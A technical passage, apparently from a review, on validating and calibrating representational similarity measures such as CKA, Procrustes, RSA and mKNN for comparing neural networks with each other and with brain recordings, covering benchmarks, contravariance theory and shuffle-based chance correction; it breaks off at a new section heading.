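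One test of sensitivity deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, until a measure showed a bigger difference from the original layer than it did between networks trained from two different random seeds. A linear classifier (a probe) was trained on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. In the last layer, CKA didn't reach this threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached it at about 85% (accuracy 70%), and PWCCA at about 55% (accuracy 75%).

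CKA favours strong directions, and a small calculation shows how much this matters here. Suppose a representation has two directions with strengths (singular values) of 10 and 3, so that the weaker one carries 9/109, or about 8%, of the variance. If we delete the weaker direction, linear CKA between the original and the damaged copy is

$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+9^2}\times 100}\approx 0.996,$$

a drop of 0.4% from a perfect score. The squared Procrustes distance, after rescaling both matrices to the same norm, is $2-2\times 10/\sqrt{109}\approx 0.084$ on a scale from 0 to 2, or about 4% of its range.

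Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a general procedure. The analyst starts with a set of representations and a function $f$ that gives each one a number, such as a probe's accuracy. The analyst takes the representation $A$ with the highest accuracy as a reference and, for every other representation $B$, computes the functional difference $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$ under the measure. The measure's grade is the rank correlation between these two lists. Ding and colleagues expected grades well below 1, because a measure has to respond to every kind of difference and $f$ captures only one. The table gives some of their Spearman correlations.

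| What varied | Function compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and components deleted (BERT) | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
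| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed (image classifier) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The main argument for Procrustes is that it always scores close to the best measure. The third row undermines the original specificity test. The 100 models in that row differ only in their fine-tuning seed and perform about equally well on ordinary inputs. But on the misleading pairs, where two sentences share their words but one doesn't follow from the other, their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. The test treats these networks as the same case even though they behave differently, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds, which looked like a fault, reflected a real difference. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), which describes both tests, still states the original specificity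 requirement that the highest score should go to the architecturally corresponding layer, whichever network it comes from.

In the last three rows, where the networks differed in how well they handled unusual inputs and the seeds covered the whole of training, every measure detected little of that difference.

### ReSi and its six tests

The largest benchmark of this kind is *ReSi*, short for representational similarity (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025). It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests follow Ding's logic. Among ten networks that differ only in their seed, a good measure should give lower scores to pairs that differ more in accuracy, or in their answers to individual inputs. Comparing individual answers is the finer test,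 since two networks can both be right 80% of the time while making different mistakes.

The other four tests create the known cases by design:

- In label randomisation, some networks learn the true labels, while others have to memorise labels that are partly or wholly random.
- In shortcut affinity, the training data contain an artificial cue that gives away the correct label, and the groups differ in how reliable the cue was.
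- In augmentation, the groups differ in how much the researchers altered the training inputs.
- In layer monotonicity, layers of one network should become less similar the further apart they are.

In the first three of these, two networks from the same group should score higher than two from different groups. The shortcut test comes closest to the problem of trivial shared features because it checks whether a measure can distinguish a network that relies on an irrelevant cue from one that doesn't. The researchers recorded activations on test inputs with randomly assigned cues, so the cue no longer predicted the label.

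No measure was best in all three domains. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision. It is closely related to mKNN, and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. Orthogonal Procrustes ranked in the top half in every domain, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

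The detailed results are more useful to an analyst than the rankings because they show where each measure fails. With an image classifier (ResNet18), CKA, RSA and Jaccard similarity all separated the shortcut groups perfectly, scoring 1.00, which means that every same-group pair ranked above every mixed pair. With BERT on film reviews, the same three measures scored 0.38, 0.47 and 0.64, and no measure scored higher than 0.64. Validating CKA on image classifiers therefore doesn't justify using it to argue that two language models rely on the same cues.

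Results also depended on how the data were prepared. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the analyst first rescales each matrix to the same overall size. For one graph network, the rescaled version correlated at 0.63 with differences in the networks' outputs, and the unrescaled version at −0.18. For BERT with randomised labels, the unrescaled version had the higher correlation, at 0.86 compared with 0.49. A full description of the method therefore includes whether the matrices were rescaled.

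Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns. Two networks from different groups may end up with similar representations, and a measure that correctly reports this similarity would get a lower score. The researchers also tested only the final hidden layer, whereas many comparisons with brains use intermediate layers.

### Separating families of vision models

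Wu and colleagues took 35 vision models that other researchers had already trained and sorted them into six families by architecture and by whether training had used labels. The architectures were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image; vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let all the patches interact; and two hybrids, Swin and ConvNeXt. All had learned from the same collection of photographs, ImageNet. On this approach, a good measure gives higher scores to two models from the same family than to two from different families.

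They summarised the separation with d′ ("d-prime"), a quantity from signal detection theory:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}} .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores, computed separately within and between families. The result is the gap between the two means in units of the typical spread.

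Suppose one measure gives within-family pairs an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and between-family pairs an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The average variance is $(0.0144+0.0256)/2=0.02$, its square root is 0.141, and $d'=0.30/0.141\approx 2.1$. A second measure gives averages of 0.96 and 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both groups. The gap between its averages is much smaller, but $d'=0.04/0.01=4$, so it separates the families better. But neither $d'$ nor the layer-matching test shows whether 0.92 is a high score.

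The table shows the results and those of a follow-up by the same group, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen within-family pair scores higher than a randomly chosen between-family pair.

| Measure | d′ (2025) | AUC (2025) | d′ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 | 3.95 |
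| Linear CKA | – | – | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.90 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.81 | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | – | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | – | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a mapping from one network to the other, those with more flexible mappings separate model families less well. Soft matching separates them best, followed by Procrustes and then linear predictivity. A flexible enough mapping can convert one family's representation into another's, so the score no longer reflects the difference between them. The gap between soft matching and Procrustes is clear in d′ but almost absent in AUC (0.899 against 0.898), so it doesn't support a strong conclusion.

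The 2026 study repeated the test on brain scans of four people looking at the same 1,000 photographs. It checked whether a visual region in one person resembled the same region in another person more than it resembled a different region. The measures ranked in much the same order. The researchers left out SVCCA and PWCCA because having far more voxels than photographs inflated their scores.

They also combined all the measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. It turns each measure's scores into a network of links between models and repeatedly updates each network with the others, so that links supported by several measures grow stronger. The d′ rose to 12.42 for vision models and 21.45 for brain regions. Part of that rise probably comes from the method itself, since every update blends a model's links with those of its nearest neighbours, which tightens any existing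 clusters. The fused scores also grouped all the self-supervised models (those trained without labels) in their own cluster, regardless of architecture. A convolutional network trained without labels was closer to a transformer trained without labels than to the same convolutional network trained with labels.

That result makes the original premise look less secure. Wu and colleagues had said in 2025 that the rule that models from the same family should cluster together was a human intuition, and that models from different families might really converge. If they do, a measure that correctly detects the convergence gets a lower d′.

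### Judging measures by behaviour

Convolutional networks and transformers differ in many ways that may not affect what they can do. A measure that separates them could be responding to how each design happens to spread information over its units. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared measures of representation with measures of behaviour to find out whether such differences matter.

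They used 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures, and 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs of objects given another object's texture. For each model, they trained a linear readout to sort the pictures into categories. They compared the models' behaviour in about ten ways, such as whether two models failed on the same pictures or confused the same categories.

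Every behavioural measure separated trained from untrained models easily, with a d′ of at least 1.82. Among the representational measures, Procrustes separated them with a d′ of 3.70, compared with 0.87 for linear predictivity and 0.53 for CCA. Behavioural measures were much worse at separating architectures, with the best averaging a d′ of only 0.65. Soft matching was the best representational measure for separating architectures, with a d′ of 1.6, so it was detecting a difference that barely showed in the models' behaviour.

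Bo and colleagues then correlated each measure's table of similarities between models with the behavioural table. The correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.64 for linear CKA, 0.52 for RSA, 0.26 for linear predictivity and 0.19 for CCA. Bo and colleagues suggest that linear predictivity does poorly because a flexible map can compress a rich representation into a simpler one. Trained networks predicted the activations of untrained ones quite well, which raised the score even after averaging over both directions of prediction.

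RSA ranks first when the known cases are model families and third when the standard is behaviour, but it has no clear rank in ReSi. The studies used different versions of RSA and different sets of models, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of standard. CCA and linear predictivity, however, perform poorly under both the model-family and behaviour standards.

Behaviour is also an imperfect standard. Bo and colleagues looked only at sorting objects, using a linear readout, and a different readout might have produced different rankings. Two systems can also reach the same answers in different ways, and detecting this is one of the main reasons to compare internal activity. Ding and colleagues decided against defining dissimilarity as a difference in function, partly because a handful of probes may miss differences that matter elsewhere.

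The right standard depends on the claim an analyst is making. If the claim is that a model and a brain region support the same judgements, Bo's test is the relevant one, because architectural differences that leave judgements unchanged don't matter. Architecture does matter if the claim is that the two systems process images by the same steps, and a measure that can't separate convolution from attention isn't sensitive enough to test that.

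### When a loose match implies a strict one

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) implies that, under some conditions, the choice of measure hardly matters. It builds on an idea that Rosa Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of match. Under weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's layer into the other's, which is what linear predictivity tests for. Under strong alignment, individual units correspond, apart from reordering and rescaling, which is closer to what soft matching tests for. Strong alignment is normally a much stricter condition, but the main theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided that the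 task uses the units there.

The reason is the nonlinear step between layers. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two units in network A have inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two units in network B receive $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, a linear map converts one pair into the other perfectly before the ReLU. After it, A's responses bend where $z_1=0$ or $z_2=0$, while B's bend along the two diagonals. No linear map can move a bend, so if the next layer uses these bends, the networks will not match there. Therefore, if the networks do match at both layers, the bends must coincide, and so must the units.

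A unit counts as used only if its input crosses zero on the task's data and its output affects the next layer. Let $m$ be the fewest used units with which any network of the given design could reach a certain level of performance, and $d$ the number of units in the layer. The theorem guarantees that the share of matched units is at least $m/d$, which depends on the task's difficulty through $m$. In a layer of 500 units, at least 80% must correspond if the task requires 400 of them, but the guarantee drops to 10% if it requires only 50, and little can then be inferred about the units from a perfect linear match.

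Another theorem covers networks whose layers contain no redundant units. If two such networks match at the final layer, the match extends back through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They connect it to a finding by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who trained copies of an image classifier from different seeds. The copies predicted each other well just before each nonlinear step, worse just after it, and well again before the next.

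RSA and CKA fit the theory less neatly because they are sensitive to duplicated units. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units of equal strength, and another has nine copies of the first unit and one of the second. Linear predictivity is perfect in both directions, but linear CKA is only $10/\sqrt{2\times 82}\approx 0.78$. Yamins and Nayebi regard such duplication as irrelevant to the task and describe ways to remove it before comparing the networks.

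They also reinterpret the behavioural results, noting that Bo's collection included random networks and others that performed poorly, which the theory's guarantees do not cover. Among networks that all perform well on a hard task, they predict that regularised linear predictivity will follow behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA, the reverse of what Bo and colleagues found. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, and doing so would be a good way to decide between the two accounts.

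The theorems don't fully support Yamins and Nayebi's conclusion that the search for the right measure is somewhat moot. The exact version requires a perfect linear match, which real networks and brains never show. The approximate version subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch and depends on constants they haven't calculated, so nobody can say what a score of 0.6, for example, guarantees. They argue that $m/d$ is probably not tiny in real networks because making models larger continues to bring gains, but they haven't measured the ratio. They also acknowledge that whether brains lack redundant units is an open question.

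For transformers, the theory suggests applying soft matching inside the blocks rather than to the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Strong alignment should appear inside the blocks, but the theory gives no reason to expect units to correspond in the stream, so soft matching may find little there.

### Moving the score while the function stays put

All these tests use representations that arose more or less naturally. A stricter test is to manipulate the data directly and see whether the similarity score can change without the function changing, or the function without the score.

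According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Davari and colleagues took two identical representations and moved a single input's activations in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although a classifier could still separate the classes. They could also alter several layers of a network so that the CKA scores between those layers matched values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behavior.

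Moving a single point can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over 100 directions, and in a copy of the data we move one input further and further away. The line along which it moves eventually accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy. CKA then mostly compares this line with the original, and for a typical input it approaches $\sqrt{100}/1000=0.01$, although the relations among the other 999 inputs haven't changed. mKNN with $k=10$ would fall only to around 0.998, even if the displaced input lost all its neighbours and about ten others each lost one. An analyst who gets a surprisingly low CKA should therefore check for outliers before concluding that two systems differ.

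In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains, stopping when the score was close to 1. Along the way, they checked how well a classifier could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the adjusted noise. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, and the classifier had to recover which.

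With CKA, or with linear regression that had no held-out test, the score could come close to 1 while the artificial data encoded the task less well than the real recordings did. The same happened in some settings with regularised regression tested on held-out conditions, so held-out testing, the usual defence of linear predictivity, wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

The optimisation also showed what each measure rewards. The noise always acquired the strongest principal component of the recordings first. Under a version of Procrustes based on angles, weaker components followed fairly soon, but under CKA they appeared only when the score was already very high. Cloos and colleagues derived the reason by replacing one component $k$ with noise of equal variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, then

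$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

where NBS (normalised Bures similarity) is the cosine of the Procrustes angle. The penalty for losing a component is quadratic in its variance for CKA and linear for NBS, which agrees with what Ding and colleagues saw when they deleted components from BERT.

Optimising two measures at once also showed which combinations of scores are possible. On one set of recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but the Procrustes score could vary widely when CKA was high. If an analyst can report only one of the two, a high Procrustes score is therefore more informative.

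Cloos and colleagues found no fixed threshold for a "good" score. They looked for the score at which the artificial data carried about 90% of the task information in the recordings. For one data set, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With the Procrustes measure, it was about 0.5 in one experiment and 0.8 in another with a very similar task.

These data are a worst case, because nobody trains ordinary networks to maximise their CKA with a monkey's brain. They show that a high score is possible without the task information, but not how often that happens. However, a researcher who tries many models, layers and settings and reports the best match is also optimising the score, though less efficiently.

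### Building known cases for a particular claim

Rankings of similarity measures vary with the domain, the layer and how the data are prepared, so the winner of a published benchmark may not be the best measure for a new comparison. It is safer to test measures on a small set of known cases that resemble the planned comparison, with the same inputs and similar numbers of units.

To test a measure for comparing models with brains, researchers can use the same region in different people as matching pairs and different regions as mismatched pairs, as Wu and colleagues did in their 2026 study. A measure that can't tell these pairs apart on the chosen photographs is unlikely to tell a good model of a brain region from a poor one.

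The mismatched cases should include networks that fit the rival explanation. In the earlier example, where a model might respond to the amount of green instead of object category, the analyst can follow ReSi's shortcut test by training several networks to recognise categories and several others to estimate greenness, then comparing them on photographs where greenness and category are no longer correlated. If a measure scores mixed pairs, with one network of each kind, as high as pairs of category networks, it can't support the claim, even if it has done well in other tests.

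## Setting the zero point: similarity expected by chance

Testing a measure on known cases shows whether it ranks pairs sensibly, but not how to interpret a single score such as 0.60. That requires knowing what the measure gives for two unrelated representations. This baseline is often well above zero, and it depends on the measure, the number of inputs and the number of units.

### Why unrelated representations score above zero

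On a finite set of inputs, two unrelated units almost always correlate slightly by chance. The numerator of linear CKA sums the squared dot products of all pairs of units, so these chance correlations add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose the model and target each have $d$ units, and every entry in both matrices is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. Dividing each dot product by $n-1$ gives a sample covariance. The covariance of two unrelated units averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$, or roughly $1/n$. There are $d^2$ pairs of units, so the numerator averages about $d^2/n$, as Gröger and colleagues prove.

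The denominator compares each matrix with itself. Within one matrix, $d$ of the squared covariances compare a unit with itself and are close to 1, while the others, nearly $d^2$ of them, are accidents of about $1/n$ each. The total is about $d+d^2/n$ for either matrix, and the denominator is the square root of the product of the two totals, which is again $d+d^2/n$. The chance level is therefore

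$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

When the two representations have different widths, $p$ and $q$ units, the formula becomes $1/\sqrt{(1+n/p)(1+n/q)}$ (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*).

Chance similarities also inflate the score when the resemblance is real. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share only part of their signal, the measured CKA still approaches 1 as both become wider while the number of inputs stays fixed. If $c$ is the true CKA, the same reasoning used for the chance level gives a measured value of about $(c+d/n)/(1+d/n)$. The table shows the results of both formulas for 1,024 inputs.

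| Units in each system | Unrelated systems | Systems with a true CKA of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A pair with nothing in common scores far higher at 8,192 units than a partly similar pair does at 128 units. The gap between the two columns also shrinks from 0.22 to 0.03, so a real resemblance becomes hard to see in the raw score.

Real activations are less random than this, because units tend to vary together. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s that equals linear CKA on centred data. They give its exact average over all possible shuffles of the rows of one matrix:

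$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta_X\beta_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \beta=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. The quantity $\beta$ is an effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 if all the units are perfectly correlated, and $d$ if they are uncorrelated and vary equally. If two networks have 4,096 units each but an effective dimension of only 20, their chance level with 1,024 inputs is 20/1,023, or about 0.02. The formula based on width would have put it at 0.80.

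Width can still be a useful warning sign. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths from the same family, using the same 1,024 images each time. As the combined width of the two networks increased, so did the score that shuffled data rarely exceeded, with a correlation of 0.88.

For mKNN, the chance level doesn't depend on width. If the two systems are unrelated, the $k$ neighbours of an input in the target are a random selection from the other $n-1$ inputs. Each of the input's $k$ neighbours in the model therefore has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among them, which is also the expected score. With $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Increasing $k$ to 100 raises it to about 0.10, but the analyst can use the same $k$ for every comparison, whereas the network determines the width.

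Gröger and colleagues also ran other measures on unrelated random data. RSA stayed near zero at every width, because it is a correlation, and chance correlations can be negative as well as positive. The average CCA correlation peaked when the number of units was close to the number of inputs. PWCCA approached its maximum once the units matched or outnumbered the inputs, while SVCCA barely changed. A score of 0.3 could therefore be far above chance for one measure and below it for another.

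### Searching many layers raises the score again

Analysts often don't know which layer of the model should match which layer of the target, so they compare every pair and report the best score. This raises the reported similarity even if no layers are related, because the highest of many chance scores is usually higher than a typical one.

Suppose the chance scores of all $M$ layer pairs have the same average $\mu$, and the probability that any one of them exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ describes their spread. The probability that at least one of them does so is then at most $M$ times as large. That limit says nothing until $t$ reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, where it first drops to 1, and beyond that point it falls quickly. Gröger and colleagues use this to show that

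$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$ no greater than 3. The argument doesn't require the layer pairs to be independent.

The sharper limit in the proof, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}+\sigma/\sqrt{2\ln M}$, grows slowly with the number of layer pairs $M$. It rises from about $3.5\sigma$ for two 12-layer networks (144 pairs) to $4.2\sigma$ for two 48-layer networks (2,304 pairs). Since this is an upper limit, the actual increase may be smaller, especially when neighbouring layers are nearly copies of each other. In practice, layers also differ in effective dimension, so a search for the highest raw CKA tends to pick pairs with a high chance level, and deeper networks have more such pairs.

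### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure. It replaces the formulas with a null distribution, the set of scores that the measure gives after the analyst has deliberately broken the link between the two systems. For a comparison that reports the best layer pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer pair with the inputs correctly matched, and record the highest score.
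2. Shuffle the rows of the target, so that the model's response to one input is paired with the target's response to another. Use the same shuffle for all the target's layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and record the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, at least 200 times.
5. Sort the shuffled scores together with the original one. For a 5% error rate and 200 shuffles, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
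6. Rescale the original score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if it doesn't exceed the threshold.

If the best layer pair scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.12, the same raw score would give 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55.

Shuffling leaves each system's activity unchanged, including its width, its effective dimension and the similarities among its layers. If the two systems are unrelated, the correct pairing is no different from a random one, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the sorted list. The probability that it takes one of the ten places above the threshold is 10/201, just under 5%.

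The shuffled data have to go through the whole search, as in step 3. If the analyst calibrated each of 144 layer pairs separately, about seven would exceed their own thresholds by chance, and the search would pick the best of those. Gröger and colleagues confirmed that calibrating pairs separately leaves some inflation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses their procedure for the best layer pair.

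Besides being convenient, the rescaling in step 6 can recover the true CKA. In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25 and 8,192 units, the related pair scored 0.917 and the unrelated pair 0.889, which is the chance level. Subtracting the chance level from the related pair's score and dividing by the difference between 1 and the chance level gives 0.028/0.111, or about 0.25. The same calculation works at every width in that example. Real calibrated scores are slightly lower because the threshold is near the top of the chance scores instead of at their average.

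Gröger and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. To measure false positives, they drew pairs of unrelated matrices, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, from normal distributions and from distributions with more extreme values. Raw scores rose with width for most measures, while calibrated scores stayed at zero, and false positives occurred in no more than about 5% of cases. In another test, they gave two unrelated artificial models between 2 and 128 layers each, with eight times as many units as inputs. The highest raw CKA increased with the number of layers, but the highest calibrated CKA didn't.

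To test power, the ability to detect a similarity that exists, they added a shared signal to both matrices. The detection rate rose quickly with signal strength, and signals spanning five or ten dimensions remained detectable under more noise than one-dimensional signals. When noise completely masked the signal, raw scores in some of these tests were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were close to zero.

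Every row of the artificial data was drawn independently, so these results show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. They don't show what kind of similarity a score above zero reflects, because shuffling breaks every link between the two systems, including any similarity that both inherited from the inputs. In vision and language models, the calibration removed most of the upward trend in CKA with model size but left the trend in mKNN almost unchanged.

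### Removing the bias from CKA directly

For CKA alone, a formula can largely replace shuffling. CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs, and the diagonal of each table holds every input's similarity to itself. These entries are large and positive in any system, so the two diagonals agree even if the rest of the tables do not.

The corrected version sets both diagonals to zero. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the tables $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, computed before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The corrected numerator is

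$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term compares the remaining entries, and the other two do the centring. Corrected CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It can be negative, so the scores of unrelated systems can average about zero.

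Statisticians had already found a similar remedy for the RV coefficient. Josse and Holmes describe a 2009 simulation in which Smilde and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two matrices from zero. The original coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while a version without the diagonals rose from 0 to 1.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction can change a comparison with brains. They compared two convolutional networks with brain scans (fMRI) of three people looking at 720 images and magnetic recordings (MEG) of three people looking at 1,854 images. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for fMRI data in the correct order than for shuffled fMRI data, and it was the same either way for MEG. Corrected CKA was about zero for all the shuffled data. For correctly ordered fMRI data, it was small but positive, and it showed the known pattern in which early visual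 regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later ones. For correctly ordered MEG data, it stayed at zero, perhaps only because the recordings were too noisy.

Uncorrected CKA scores differed between shuffled brain data and random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggested that CKA was detecting a general pattern typical of brain recordings. The formula in Josse and Holmes offers a simpler explanation, because the average score after shuffling depends only on the number of inputs and the effective dimension of each matrix. Brain data have a lower effective dimension than independent random numbers because neighbouring voxels vary together. Murphy and colleagues also tried random data with the same mean and spread as each voxel, and these scored like ordinary random numbers. But this matching leaves out the correlations between voxels, which strongly affect the effective dimension.

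Later papers report similar checks. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to a representation or shuffling the pairs, both of which destroy real correspondence, raised uncorrected CKA but not corrected CKA. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, and found a corrected CKA of at most 0.00054 on shuffled pairs. For independent Gaussian data of the same size, the uncorrected chance level would be about 0.04 to 0.08, so the correction is still useful with 25,000 inputs.

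Gröger and colleagues compared their calibration with corrected CKA on artificial data, and the two agreed closely. For a single pair of layers, the correction therefore sets the zero point with less computation. However, it doesn't account for a search over many layers, and other measures need either their own formulas or the shuffling procedure.

### When the recording misses most of the units

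Correcting for a limited number of inputs fixes the zero point of the scale, but the top can also be wrong. Experimenters usually record a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Two samples from the same region would differ somewhat, so even a perfect match could score well below 1.

Chun and colleagues calculated how far the score falls. Let $\gamma$ be the effective dimension of a system and $Q$ the number of its units that the experimenter records. Each system then has a factor $r=1+(\gamma-1)/Q$, which is close to 1 only if the recorded units far outnumber the effective dimensions. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the factors for the two systems, corrected CKA is on average about

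$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{r_1\,r_2}} .$$

With 200 recorded units and an effective dimension of 300 in both systems, two identical populations would have a CKA of about 0.40. The score is this low because the denominator of CKA compares each recording with itself. The denominator therefore includes every unit paired with itself, which makes it too large. The numerator has no such pairs when the two systems have separate units.

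This is why Chun and colleagues disagree with part of Murphy's interpretation. Murphy and colleagues found that corrected CKA gives zero for random matrices of any width, and took this to mean that the number of units no longer mattered. Chun and colleagues point out that a true score of zero stays zero whatever we divide it by. The number of units still affects the score of every pair that has something in common.

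Their own estimator leaves out the terms that pair a unit with itself or an input with itself. They tested it on electrode recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys. They first split the electrodes in one area of one monkey into two groups, which should match perfectly on average. The existing estimators scored well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, the new estimate was about 0.6 for V1 (the first visual area in the cortex), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, the last of the three. These values are a more realistic standard for a model than 1, since another monkey's IT reaches only about 0.3.

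The estimator isn't suitable for every comparison. In Gröger's artificial data with a shared signal, it stayed near its maximum at all widths, far above both the calibrated score and ordinary corrected CKA. This is probably because it estimates the score for an unlimited number of units of the same kind, where noise that is independent in each unit would average out and leave only the shared signal. That estimate makes sense for a brain region in which most neurons went unrecorded. For a network layer, the analyst has every unit, so there is usually no larger population to estimate, and the noise in those units is part of what the next layer receives.

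Even this estimator is somewhat biased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They also argue that setting the zero point by resampling doesn't correct the errors caused by having too few inputs or units. They propose measuring the squared distance between the two similarity tables without dividing it by anything, because this quantity has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks with more inputs and neurons, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. But a distance of zero means that the two systems are identical, and the distance has no fixed maximum, so judging whether two systems are more alike than unrelated ones still requires working out what unrelated ones would score.

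### Inputs that come in groups

The guarantee behind the shuffling procedure assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two systems are unrelated, every way of pairing their rows is equally plausible. Grouped inputs can break this assumption.

Suppose the inputs are 1,000 video frames, 20 from each of 50 videos. Frames from the same video look almost the same, so nearly any system will place them close together. Suppose two systems share only this grouping and otherwise arrange the frames at random. With $k=10$, each frame's neighbours in either system are 10 of the 19 other frames from its video, so the expected mKNN is 10/19, or about 0.53. Shuffling all the frames removes the shared grouping and lowers the score to about 10/999, or 0.01. The calibrated score would be about 0.5, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the systems agree about the content of individual frames.

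Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. The analyst can either shuffle frames within each video or move whole videos as blocks. Both keep frames from the same video together, so the shuffled scores in this example also average about 0.53 and the calibrated score falls to around zero. Moving whole videos also breaks any agreement about which videos are alike, so it suits a claim about videos, while shuffling within them suits a claim about frames. Using blocks also limits the number of possible shuffles, since five videos can be arranged in only 120 ways.

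The calculation would be the same for 20 photographs from each of 50 object categories, but the grouping might then be what the analyst wants to test. If the claim is that a model and a brain region both group photographs by category, shuffling only within categories would keep that resemblance in every shuffled score, and calibration would remove it. The analyst should instead shuffle across categories and restrict the shuffles only by groupings that the claim treats as trivial, such as which photographs came from the same camera.

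## Removing similarity inherited from the inputs

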